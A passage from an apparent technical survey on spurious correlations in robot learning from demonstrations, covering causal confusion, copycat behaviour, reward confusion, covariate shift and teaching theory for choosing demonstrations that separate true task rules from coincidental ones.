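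Another remedy is to give the network a few labelled examples of each symbol and compare new images with them. This needs fewer labels, but the images of each symbol must form a distinct group in the network's internal representation. If that representation groups objects mainly by colour, a blue mug may be closer to the wrong examples.

None of these remedies is reliable in every setting. Researchers have tested four of them, including image labels and labelled examples, on the driving benchmark BDD-OIA, and none removed every shortcut. An ensemble of networks can reveal some of the shortcuts that remain. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains several networks to fit the same data while encouraging them to assign different meanings to the symbols. If the networks disagree about *mug*, the data do not determine what it means. In practice, 5 to 10 networks were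 enough.

A vision-language model, which processes images and text, could supply the image labels more cheaply than people. Marconato and colleagues warn that these labels may be noisy, citing 2025 work by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Newer models may do better, but a low error rate on the demonstrations would not show that their labels are reliable on other images. A model that labels every red object as a mug would make no mistakes on the kitchen recordings. Someone would have to check its labels on blue mugs and red bowls to expose the error.

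## Is this the same failure as causal confusion in imitation learning?

Many robots learn from demonstrations without a formula. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed, then lets the policy act on its own. Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on correlates of the expert's actions instead of their causes. It resembles the confusion between *mug* and *red* because in both cases a wrong answer fits the demonstrations about as well as the right one. The two differ mainly in what later breaks the correlation and in how much evidence the demonstrations contain against the wrong answer.

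### The brake light

The standard example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the light is off, so the network doesn't brake.

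In the causal graph for this example, Xᵗ is the variables the expert observes at time t, and Aᵗ is the expert's action. Some of these variables influence the action, and the others are nuisance variables, which can correlate with the action without influencing it. The previous state and action, Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], affect all the current variables. If the driver was braking a moment ago, the light is now on, and the driver is probably still braking because the pedestrian is still there. De Haan and colleagues therefore call Zᵗ a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate.

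Once the imitator is driving, its own actions replace the expert's in Zᵗ, and the light no longer indicates what the expert would do. To act well, the imitator needs to know what the expert would do if someone set the variables by hand, written p(Aᵗ | do(Xᵗ)). Switching on the brake light by hand would not make an expert brake. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner that correctly predicts the expert's responses to such interventions must have identified the true causes.

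### More information, worse driving

To test the idea, they added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small digit on the screen. For comparison, they trained other policies on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

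All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data. Those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance or never matched it. In Pong, the policy with the digit predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the policy without it, but scored lower when playing the game.

They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' published driving results from a realistic video game, which covered one policy that received the car's past positions and one that did not.

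| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history had lower perplexity than the one without, meaning it predicted the expert's choices better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

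### Choosing a subset of causes

If the expert observes n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to learn a policy for every set, then use new evidence to choose between them:

1. For each training example, draw a random mask G, a list of n zeros and ones. Hide the variables marked zero and train one network to predict the expert's action from the remaining variables and the mask. The network then contains a policy for each mask.
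2. Try out some of the masks. In one version, the robot uses a mask's policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. In the other, the learner finds states where the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there.
3. Use linear regression to estimate how much each variable helps or hurts. Favour the promising masks in the next round, and finally return the most probable one.

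The regression avoids testing every mask. Hopper's 14 variables allow 16,384 masks, and the 30 variables used to summarize a Pong image allow about a billion.

With trial runs, the method approached the performance of the unconfounded policies on MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes, and it selected the true causes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an existing method that matches the expert's behaviour through trial and error, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. On Pong and one of the other Atari games, trial runs recovered all the performance lost because of the digit.

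Expert queries closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, the usual method, in which an expert labels the states a learner visits. They didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

The method also needs variables that separate causes from nuisances. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables together by rotating them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Causes and nuisances are harder to separate in camera images. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for causes into a modern imitation network, but the network's image representation has 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset. Other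 recent methods, such as *GABRIL* (2025), use a person's gaze to indicate what matters.

A learner might try to find the causes by applying a standard statistical test to the recordings, which checks whether a variable still provides information about the action once the past is known. The table shows the results for MountainCar with the previous action added.

| Variable | Information about the action | Information once the past is known |
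|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

The test wrongly suggests that none of the variables is a cause. In MountainCar, the past fully determines the car's current state, so the current state adds almost no information. Something similar happens with *mug* and *red* in the kitchen recordings, where once a learner knows one of them at each step, the other adds no information.

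### Why tasks with several stages are exposed

An imitator could avoid many nuisance variables by looking only at the current image, but temporal tasks often can't be done that way. In one task from *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a robot must put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. A lemon is invisible once it is in the bowl, so the current image doesn't show how many remain. In another task, the robot must enter the password 1112134, so it needs to know how many times it has pressed "1". A formula's automaton tracks this kind of progress in its stages, whereas a cloned policy has to infer it from past observations, which also reveal what the expert was just doing.

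*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the resulting copycat problem, in which the imitator repeats the previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only once in the recording, when the light changes. On the road, the policy repeats its own last action instead, so once it has stopped at the light it never pulls away.

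They expected the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can recover past actions from its observations. To look for it in six simulated robot tasks, they trained a separate model to predict each action from the previous nine. If an imitator copies its own past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. This was true in all six tasks, and some simulated robots never started moving. In Hopper, the prediction error was about one-eighth as large for the imitator as for the expert.

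Their remedy trains the imitator's internal representation to discard information about the previous action unless that information helps predict the next one. It needs no expert queries or trial runs, but someone must know in advance that the previous action is the nuisance variable. A user who forbids *red* in a formula needs the same kind of knowledge.

Newer imitation methods have changed the problem without removing it. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared older policies, which predict a single best action, with diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. The older policies still copied past actions too much, while the diffusion policies' actions depended too little on earlier ones. Training diffusion policies with long histories to predict past actions as well as future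 ones tripled their average success rate.

Later studies disagree about how general this improvement is. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) used past-action prediction throughout but did not always get good results with long histories. It found that freezing the image-processing part of the network, another of Torne and colleagues' choices, contributed to the success. Sobol Mark and colleagues, however, found that freezing it made their policies substantially worse.

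Sobol Mark and colleagues also tested whether a better training signal could solve the problem. For the password task, they trained the network to report how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which is the information it needs. The network's reports became more accurate on unseen expert recordings. But on the robot's own attempts, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to count in a way that worked only on histories like the expert's. They conclude that the main problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations show very few of them.

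Their own method gives the policy the current image plus a few keyframes, which are images of important moments such as a button press or an opened drawer. A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the images once a second, and the system keeps the first frame of each run of "yes" answers. The table shows success rates on four real-robot tasks.

| Task | Current image only | Full history | Full history with past-action prediction | Keyframes |
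|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replace a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

With full history, the marshmallow robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Predicting past actions helped less in this task because the arm pulls away the same way whether or not it has picked anything up.

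The keyframe detector is much like a labelling function for a single proposition, and the designer chooses which events it detects. A formula learner benefits in the same way because its traces leave out most of the incidental detail in a recording. The formula cannot refer to the last action unless the designer includes a proposition for it. Longer demonstrations still create more accidental regularities among the propositions that remain. Eight events in sequence satisfy 28 pairwise orders, and each order could become a rule. Keyframes also don't remove a correlation within the important moment, such as the red colour of every mug the robot picks up.

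Simple copying also persists in recent systems. *Workspace Models* (2026) lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour among the obstacles to giving robots access to their history, and *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) studies the problem in driving. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to imitate a drone pilot in simulation. On held-out expert flights, the median error in the first velocity command was only 0.02 metres per second, but the policy completed none of 60 missions.

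To find out why, Lee swapped parts of the policy's input between flights. Replacing the last command changed the drone's next command by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01, so the policy was almost entirely repeating its last command. When Lee removed the last command from the input, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Labelling the states that the drone itself visited raised success to 21.1% at best, and further rounds brought no improvement. Lee trained each version only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

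A swap test shows what a policy depends on, but not whether the policy should depend on it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), an audit of robot policies with memory, replaced a robot's history with one from an episode with the opposite target. Success fell to 0 of 48 for each policy, and the robot went for the other episode's target every time. The task required remembering the target, so these policies should depend on their history.

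### When the learner infers a reward

A learned reward resembles a formula more closely than a cloned policy does, because the reward and the formula both define good behaviour and leave another program to produce it. Tien and colleagues extended the idea of causal confusion to learned rewards, using a graph in which the true reward depends on some features and only correlates with others. As described earlier, their learned rewards did well on held-out comparisons, but robots trained on them succeeded much less often than robots trained on the true reward.

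The fault lay in the learned reward rather than the training algorithm. To check this, the researchers used the learned rewards to score both the failing robots and the robots trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the failing robots averaged 45.0 and the others averaged 3.4, so the algorithm had found behaviour that the learned reward favoured. The failing robot folded its arm and spun quickly, because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

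Removing irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot, whose error involved a feature that does matter, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In the itch-scratching task, more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant features were not enough. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a feature called "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has performed the scratching motion correctly. The learner already had the measurements needed to compute it. The new feature amounts to a proposition, so well-chosen propositions may make some of these errors less likely.

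Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, call this failure reward confusion and provide six small grid tasks for studying it. In some, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every good recording ends with the agent standing still at the goal, a learner can mistake still water for success, and the trained agent can earn the learned reward by stopping anywhere. In another, the agent has to fetch a key. In 90% of the training episodes, the key is yellow and the other object is not, but at test time either object can be any colour.

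In their method, a person ranks recordings from best to worst, and the method selects each new recording by how much its rank should reduce the learner's uncertainty. In a task with lava, the learner's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The method had the highest average on five of the six tasks. The difference came mainly from in how many of the five training runs the learner learned the false goal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is weak with so few runs.

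More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) argues that a comparison alone provides little information when irrelevant features accompany the preferred behaviour. It asks people to explain their choices, and reports much less causal confusion as a result. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a similar causal graph to rewards for language models, where the nuisance variable may be response length. In a related failure, goal misgeneralization, a trained agent pursues the wrong goal even though its training reward was correct.

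### Matching the parts

The table pairs the elements of imitation learning with those of formula learning.

| Imitating a driver | Learning the kitchen formula |
|---|---|
| The expert's action at each step | The verdict that a trace is correct |
| A nuisance variable, such as the brake light | A coincident proposition, such as *red* |
| The subset of variables that cause the action | The set of propositions in the formula |
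| Low error on held-out recordings | A formula that accepts every held-out demonstration |
| Switching on the light and watching the expert | Showing a teacher a trip with a blue mug |

Substitutions closely resemble causal confusion. The brake light and *red* are both good predictors in the recordings, so testing on more recordings of the same kind doesn't reveal the mistake of relying on them. In both cases, a learner can find out whether the suspect variable matters by changing it while holding the real cause fixed.

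The match is weaker for extra ordering constraints. An imitator that uses the right variables can still combine them wrongly, but de Haan and colleagues search only for the right subset. That search could remove *window* from the kitchen formula, but not the rule that the fork must come before the spoon, because the fork and spoon both appear in the true formula too. The feeding robot made a comparable mistake by using a relevant feature in the wrong way.

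### What breaks the correlation, and what the data can refute

In the brake-light example, the imitator itself breaks the correlation. The light indicated braking because a competent driver was in control, which is no longer true once the imitator takes over. The imitator's first mistake changes its next observation, which can lead to another mistake.

A formula learner's actions don't change the colour of the mugs, so the wrong formula may work for years until someone buys a blue mug. Some errors in imitation learning also involve features that the robot's actions don't affect. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Each motion occurred more often with one background colour, so the policy could rely on the background. Rebalancing the demonstrations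 raised success to 84%.

However, a planner can break a correlation without any change in the household. If a red bowl has always been in the kitchen and is closer than the mug, a planner following F(red and F sink) will choose the bowl on its first trip. The demonstrators never touched the bowl, but the planner searches for the easiest behaviour that the formula allows. The spinning arm and the agent that stops anywhere to settle its water are failures of the same kind. The formula error is therefore more like reward confusion than like the copycat problem.

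The demonstrations also provide different evidence. A driving dataset contains both braking and accelerating, so an imitator that always brakes makes many errors, and even the copycat policy makes one each time the driver changes action. A formula learner with only successful demonstrations has a single label, "correct", for each whole trace. Even the formula "true" predicts that label perfectly, so the learner can fit the data without including the real causes. When *mug* and *red* are co-extensive, swapping one for the other in a formula causes no errors on the demonstrations, not even the one per recording that the copycat makes.

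The learner's mistake is easier to find in a formula, because a reader can see *red* in it as long as the symbols are grounded correctly. Finding out what a policy uses takes an experiment, such as Lee's input swaps. De Haan and colleagues checked their Pong policy by varying the parts of the image code that the method had marked as nuisances and regenerating the picture. The digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed the same.

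### Is it only covariate shift?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of what researchers call causal confusion is covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the learner's own actions. Under covariate shift, the inputs a learner encounters in use differ from those in training, but the right response to each input stays the same.

Spencer and colleagues argue that the supposed confounder Zᵗ, the previous state and action, causes no true confounding in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, because the learner can observe all the variables. The expert would respond to a state in the same way whether the state arose naturally or someone set it by hand, so plain behavioural cloning would learn the correct policy from unlimited data covering every situation. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to limited data or to a network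 that cannot represent the expert's policy.

Their experiments support this. With 25 expert recordings per task, plain cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and slightly outperformed the expert on another robot, HalfCheetah. They also repeated earlier experiments, including those by de Haan and colleagues, with better optimization and different networks, and report reasonable results.

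If the network cannot represent the expert's policy exactly, small errors can accumulate. Let ε be the error rate on the expert's states and T the number of steps. The worst-case number of mistakes grows as T²ε for plain cloning, but as Tε for a learner that can query the expert about the states it visits. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, these expressions equal 100 and 1. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can replace the queries if the expert at least occasionally visits every state that the learner will visit. The learner then gives more weight to demonstrations of states that it visits more often than the expert did.

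The same condition determines whether reweighting could help in the kitchen. Suppose 1% of the demonstrations involve a blue mug, but half of the trips in the new household will. Each blue-mug demonstration should then count 50 times. If none of the demonstrations involves a blue mug, there is nothing to reweight. A richer class of formulas or better optimization would not help either, because F(red and F sink) and the true formula both fit the demonstrations without error.

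The objection is therefore largely right about the cause of the *mug* and *red* error. The learner can observe both propositions, and no hidden variable is needed to explain the mistake. The demonstrations don't include cases where one is true and the other is false. Sobol Mark and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis for robots with memory, and on their mug task, a policy with full history matched the keyframe method once it had enough demonstrations. But calling the problem covariate shift doesn't make it easier to solve when the missing cases never occur in the demonstrator's kitchen, because someone still has to create one or ask about it.

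Spencer and colleagues also concede that a hidden cause would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* treats the brake-light example as such a case. A road hazard makes the driver brake, which switches on the light. If the imitator's camera doesn't show the hazard, more recordings won't reveal it.

A formula learner has a hidden cause when no proposition describes something that matters to the demonstrator. Suppose the task is to bring dirty mugs to the sink, but the designer has provided no proposition for dirt. Dirty mugs in this household are usually on the table, so the learned formula requires a mug from the table. In a household where people leave dirty mugs by the bed, the right response to "mug on the table" is different, so this is no longer covariate shift. Tien and colleagues found that a feeding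 robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4% when the reward learner could not observe the food on the spoon. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the task but hardly at all for performing it.

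## Which demonstrations break a correlation, and how many are needed?

A separating demonstration is a correct demonstration in which a spurious correlation fails. If every recorded mug is red, for example, a correct demonstration with a blue mug is a separating one. The number needed is easiest to count for a strict learner, which keeps every rule that all the demonstrations satisfy and joins the rules with "and". Pardowitz and colleagues' precedence graph handles orderings this way. A strict learner never drops a rule for being long or improbable, so only a demonstration that breaks the rule can remove it. The counts for this learner are calculated rather than measured.

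### What a blue mug removes

The table shows four false rules that fit the two original kitchen demonstrations, and what one more correct demonstration does to each.

| Extra demonstration | F(red and F sink) | F(mug and red and F sink) | (not mug) U window | (not red) U mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug straight to the sink: {mug, red}, {mug, red, sink} | Keeps | Keeps | Removes | Keeps |
| Blue mug by way of the window: {window}, {mug}, {mug, sink} | Removes | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
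| Blue mug straight to the sink: {}, {mug}, {mug, sink} | Removes | Removes | Removes | Keeps |
| Red bowl moved aside, then a blue mug: {red}, {}, {mug}, {mug, sink} | Keeps | Removes | Removes | Removes |

The rule in the last column, (not red) U mug, forbids the robot from holding a red object before it has held a mug. It fits the original recordings because the first red object in each was the mug. The direct trip with a blue mug doesn't remove this rule, because nothing red appears in it. Moving the red bowl first does remove it, but that trip satisfies F(red and F sink), since the robot holds something red and later reaches the sink. No single correct demonstration can remove both rules, so the kitchen task needs at least two new ones. The demonstrations in the last two rows of the table are enough to remove all four rules.

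Correct demonstrations cannot rule out the wrong formula F((red or mug) and F sink), because it is true whenever the robot takes a mug to the sink. Only a failed demonstration can, such as a trip labeled wrong in which the robot takes a red bowl to the sink without a mug. The strict learner does not need this example, because it also keeps F(mug and F sink), which implies the weaker formula. A learner that returns only one of the formulas that fit might return the weaker one, so it needs either the failed demonstration or a reason to prefer the stricter formula.

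### Leaving the variation to chance

Most demonstrators don't plan their recordings around a learner's possible mistakes. Suppose there are n irrelevant yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the mug is red or the lamp is on, and a fair coin sets each one afresh in every demonstration. An attribute has the same value in all m demonstrations if the coin lands heads every time or tails every time, which has probability 2 × (1/2)^m = 2^(1−m). The expected number of attributes that are still constant is therefore

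n × 2^(1−m)

With ten attributes, the expected number that stay constant is 5 after two demonstrations, about 0.6 after five and 0.02 after ten. For a 95% chance that none is constant, the learner needs 9 demonstrations with ten attributes, 12 with 100 and 16 with 1,000. When attributes vary like fair coin flips, adding many irrelevant ones therefore requires only a few more demonstrations.

Real attributes are rarely split evenly. If 90% of mugs are red, the chance that m demonstrations all use red ones is 0.9^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 29. If 99% are red, it takes 299 demonstrations. In a household with only red mugs, no number of demonstrations will include a mug of another color. These figures also assume that the mug in each demonstration is drawn independently, so 29 demonstrations in a home with one mug count as a single draw.

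### Reversing the orders

In Shah and colleagues' task, waypoints 1, 3 and 5 must be visited in that order, while 2 and 4 can be visited at any point. Three of the ten pairs of waypoints therefore have a required order, and the other seven are free. After a first demonstration in the order 1-3-5-2-4, the strict learner has an ordering rule for every pair, so seven of its ten rules are false.

The demonstration 4-2-1-3-5 removes all seven. It puts 2 and 4 before the other three waypoints instead of after them, and reverses the order of 2 and 4. The required orders are the same in both demonstrations, so they stay.

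More demonstrations are needed to break the correlations if the orders are random. Suppose the demonstrator picks uniformly each time from the 5!/3! = 20 valid orders. Waypoint 2 is then equally likely to come before 1, between 1 and 3, between 3 and 5, or after 5, so it comes before 1 with probability 1/4, before 3 with probability 1/2 and before 5 with probability 3/4. The same holds for waypoint 4, and 2 and 4 are equally likely to come in either order. One order is therefore three times as likely as the other in four of the free pairs, and both orders are equally likely in the other three.

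If one order of a pair has probability p, all m demonstrations agree on the pair with probability p^m + (1 − p)^m. The expected number of false orders left is

4 × [(3/4)^m + (1/4)^m] + 3 × 2^(1−m)

| Demonstrations | Expected false orders left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 |

After ten demonstrations, pairs with a preference make up nearly all of the remainder. This roughly matches the fading of extra orders that Shah and colleagues observed, although their learner works differently.

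Habits further increase the number of demonstrations needed. Suppose people place the fork before the spoon when setting 67 of every 71 dinner tables, each table has both pieces, and the demonstrations are independent. A learner would then need 52 demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception. A teacher who knows about this correlation can supply the exception in the second demonstration.

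### The least number of orders to show

The five-waypoint result is a case of a theorem about partial orders, which can leave some pairs of items unordered. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, define a linear extension of a partial order as a complete ordering of the items that respects every order the partial order requires. A correct demonstration that performs each subtask once is a linear extension of the task's true order.

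The strict learner keeps the orders that all the demonstrations share. Dushnik and Miller define the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of complete orderings whose shared orders are exactly the ones it requires. The fewest demonstrations that can leave the learner with no false orders is therefore the order dimension of the task. They also cite a proof that if a partial order leaves two items free, some complete ordering that respects it puts them in one order and another puts them in the reverse, so demonstrations can in principle remove every false order.

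For many household tasks, two are enough. If the task consists of separate chains of subtasks, the teacher can perform the chains one after another, then perform the same chains in the opposite sequence. If the task is a forest, the teacher always does a subtask before anything below it, taking the branches from left to right in one demonstration and from right to left in the other. These two patterns cover every order that Shah and colleagues' priors can generate. For their dinner table, one suitable pair is:

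- large plate, smaller plate, bowl, fork, knife, spoon, glass, mug;
- mug, glass, spoon, knife, fork, large plate, smaller plate, bowl.

Together these would remove all 25 false orders from a strict learner, including the fork rule that the Bayesian learner still had after 71 unplanned demonstrations.

Some tasks need more than two demonstrations. Suppose a cook has three cupboards and three dishes, and each dish needs ingredients from every cupboard except the one with its own number. The cook can then start dish 1 before opening cupboard 1, but only a demonstration can show this. In it, the cook opens cupboards 2 and 3, starts dish 1, opens cupboard 1, and only then starts dishes 2 and 3. Because cupboards 2 and 3 are opened before dishes 2 and 3 are started, the same demonstration cannot also show that dish 2 can start before cupboard 2 is opened, or dish 3 before cupboard 3. Each dish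 therefore needs its own demonstration, and the task has dimension three. With n cupboards and n dishes the dimension is n, and Dushnik and Miller use this pattern to prove that partial orders of every dimension exist.

A computer can quickly check whether two demonstrations are enough for a given task. Checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large task. In practice, a teacher can make each new demonstration reverse as many of the remaining false orders as possible.

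### What teaching theory adds

A teacher might face learners other than the strict one. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) study a learner that may choose any hypothesis that fits the labelled examples. They define the teaching dimension of a class of concepts as the number of examples needed to teach the hardest concept in the class, when the teacher picks the best examples for each concept.

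For conjunctions ("this and this and not that") over n yes-or-no variables, of which r are relevant, they prove that the number is exactly min(r + 2, n + 1). One of their examples has five variables and a target that requires the first to be false and the second and fifth to be true:

| Example | Label | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 01001 | Correct | Starting point |
| 01111 | Correct | The third and fourth variables are irrelevant |
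| 11001 | Wrong | The first variable matters |
| 00001 | Wrong | The second variable matters |
| 01000 | Wrong | The fifth variable matters |

Two correct examples are enough to identify all the irrelevant variables, however many there are, because the teacher changes them all at once between the two. The teacher has to change the relevant variables one at a time, because if a wrong example differed from a correct one in two of them, the learner could not tell which one made it wrong.

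The bound drops to min(r + 1, n) if the conjunction can only require variables to be true. One correct example in which every irrelevant variable is false then replaces the two needed otherwise. For instance, the direct blue-mug trip eliminates any rule that requires something red.

The r wrong examples are for learners that might ignore a real requirement. The strict learner starts by requiring everything, so it needs only the correct examples. This helps in robotics, where failures are hard to record. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with an earlier one by Natarajan, for a learner that always picks the most specific hypothesis. For conjunctions, Natarajan's measure is two examples.

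The small numbers depend on the class being simple. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which the target accepts every example and each rival rejects exactly one, so the teacher has to show them all. Something similar can happen in the kitchen if the designer supplies a proposition for each colour. Recordings with only red mugs fit "never hold a blue mug", "never hold a green mug" and so on. A blue mug rules out only the rule against blue, so if each trip involves one mug, the teacher needs a trip for every colour. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that formulas built from "and" and "or", even fairly short ones, have an exponential teaching dimension. LTL includes these formulas, so no small number of examples can work for every short LTL formula.

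### Choosing demonstrations by computer

Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest set of teaching examples is the same problem as minimum set cover. Each wrong hypothesis is an item to cover, and each possible example covers the hypotheses it rules out. The problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum by repeatedly choosing the example that rules out the most remaining hypotheses. In the table for the kitchen example above, the greedy method picks one of the last two rows and then the other.

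In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) apply this idea to demonstrations. Their learner infers a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Each demonstrated action rules out the weights under which another action would have been better. Their algorithm, SCOT, computes every constraint that the demonstrator's full policy puts on the weights, drops the redundant ones, and then greedily picks demonstrations until they cover the rest.

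The starting position can matter as much as the behaviour. In one small grid, a path that avoids a grey cell without a detour is consistent with grey and white cells being equally good. A path from the top right corner, where avoiding the grey cell requires a detour, provides all the information in the policy. Similarly, someone teaching a robot in a kitchen could start it next to a red bowl and have it walk past the bowl to fetch a mug.

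Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes on 20 random grids with eight features. SCOT chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, after which the learner's policy took a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The earlier method stopped after 5 to 8 pairs, depending on its settings, and left 19 to 31% of actions wrong. It measures progress by the remaining volume of possible weights, which can become tiny while important alternatives remain in it, so the method can stop before the demonstrations are sufficient.

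### Learners that expect a good teacher

A learner can also take the teacher's choice of examples as evidence. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with two examples that satisfy an unknown rule, 0100 and 0111. Most people would guess that the first two digits matter, because a helpful teacher would have changed them if they didn't. The paper turns this reasoning into a formal protocol in which two examples are enough to teach any conjunction, without the teacher and learner agreeing on a code beforehand.

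Brown and Niekum built a similar assumption into a Bayesian learner, so it favours rewards that make the demonstrations look informative as well as optimal. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than the standard version when SCOT chose the demonstrations.

The assumption that the teacher is helpful misleads the learner if nobody chose the demonstrations to teach it. If a household has only red mugs, the mugs' colour never changes in its recordings, and the learner would take this as a sign that colour matters. It would be more confident in this false rule than a learner that made no assumption about the teacher.

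Even people who mean to teach seldom vary everything that is irrelevant. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach a robot the concept "house", a pink triangle on top of a square. The size of both pieces and the colour of the square didn't matter. Only 2 of the 24 gave a correct example that changed all three irrelevant features at once. In a follow-up, asking people to use as few examples as possible made little difference. Of ten people who were told the optimal strategy, seven managed the step that changes the irrelevant features, but only one taught the whole concept in the minimum five examples. Most had trouble with the incorrect examples, which show what is not a house. This suggests that a short instruction, "change everything that doesn't matter and do it again", could provide much of the benefit of the optimal strategy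 for a learner that needs only correct demonstrations, although a kitchen is much harder to rearrange than paper shapes.

### What the counts take for granted

The two-demonstration results require a teacher who knows which features the learner considers. The teacher of a formula learner can at least read the list of propositions, but no such list exists for detectors trained on images.

The learner must also be able to express the true task. The three-part template cannot express F(mug and F sink), so the correct trace {sink}, {mug}, {sink} rules out (not sink) U mug and leaves only F mug and F sink. That formula is too weak because it also accepts traces in which the robot goes to the sink and then picks up a mug without returning to the sink.

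The necessary combinations have to be physically possible. If the window is in the only passage to the cupboard, no demonstrator can avoid it, and demonstrations can't rule out the window rule until someone opens another route. The minimum number of demonstrations can also exceed the order dimension if the room or the robot's body makes some of the linear extensions impossible.

Finally, the demonstrations must be correct. A strict learner deletes a true rule after one mistake, so collecting more demonstrations to remove false rules also puts true ones at risk. If each demonstration has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking a particular true order, the chance of losing that order is 76% after 71 demonstrations, but only 4% after two. A more forgiving learner could delete a rule only after two demonstrations break it. The teacher would then perform the designed pair twice, for four demonstrations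 in total, and the chance of losing the true order would be about 0.2%. Planned variation is therefore useful even when demonstrations are easy to collect, because it reduces the number of demonstrations in which a mistake could occur.

### When the teacher does not know what the learner considers

Changing every irrelevant attribute at once correlates the attributes with each other. If one demonstration uses a large red mug with the lamp on, and the next uses a small blue mug with the lamp off, no attribute is constant, but size, color and lamp state are perfectly correlated. A learner that considers conditional rules could conclude that the lamp must be on whenever the mug is red.

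A full factorial design removes all such rules by showing every combination of the attributes. Three yes-or-no attributes take 8 demonstrations, and ten take 1,024. A pairwise design is much cheaper. It shows every combination of any two attributes at least once, so it removes every false rule that involves only two of them. Four demonstrations are enough for three attributes:

| Demonstration | Red mug | Large mug | Lamp on |
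|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

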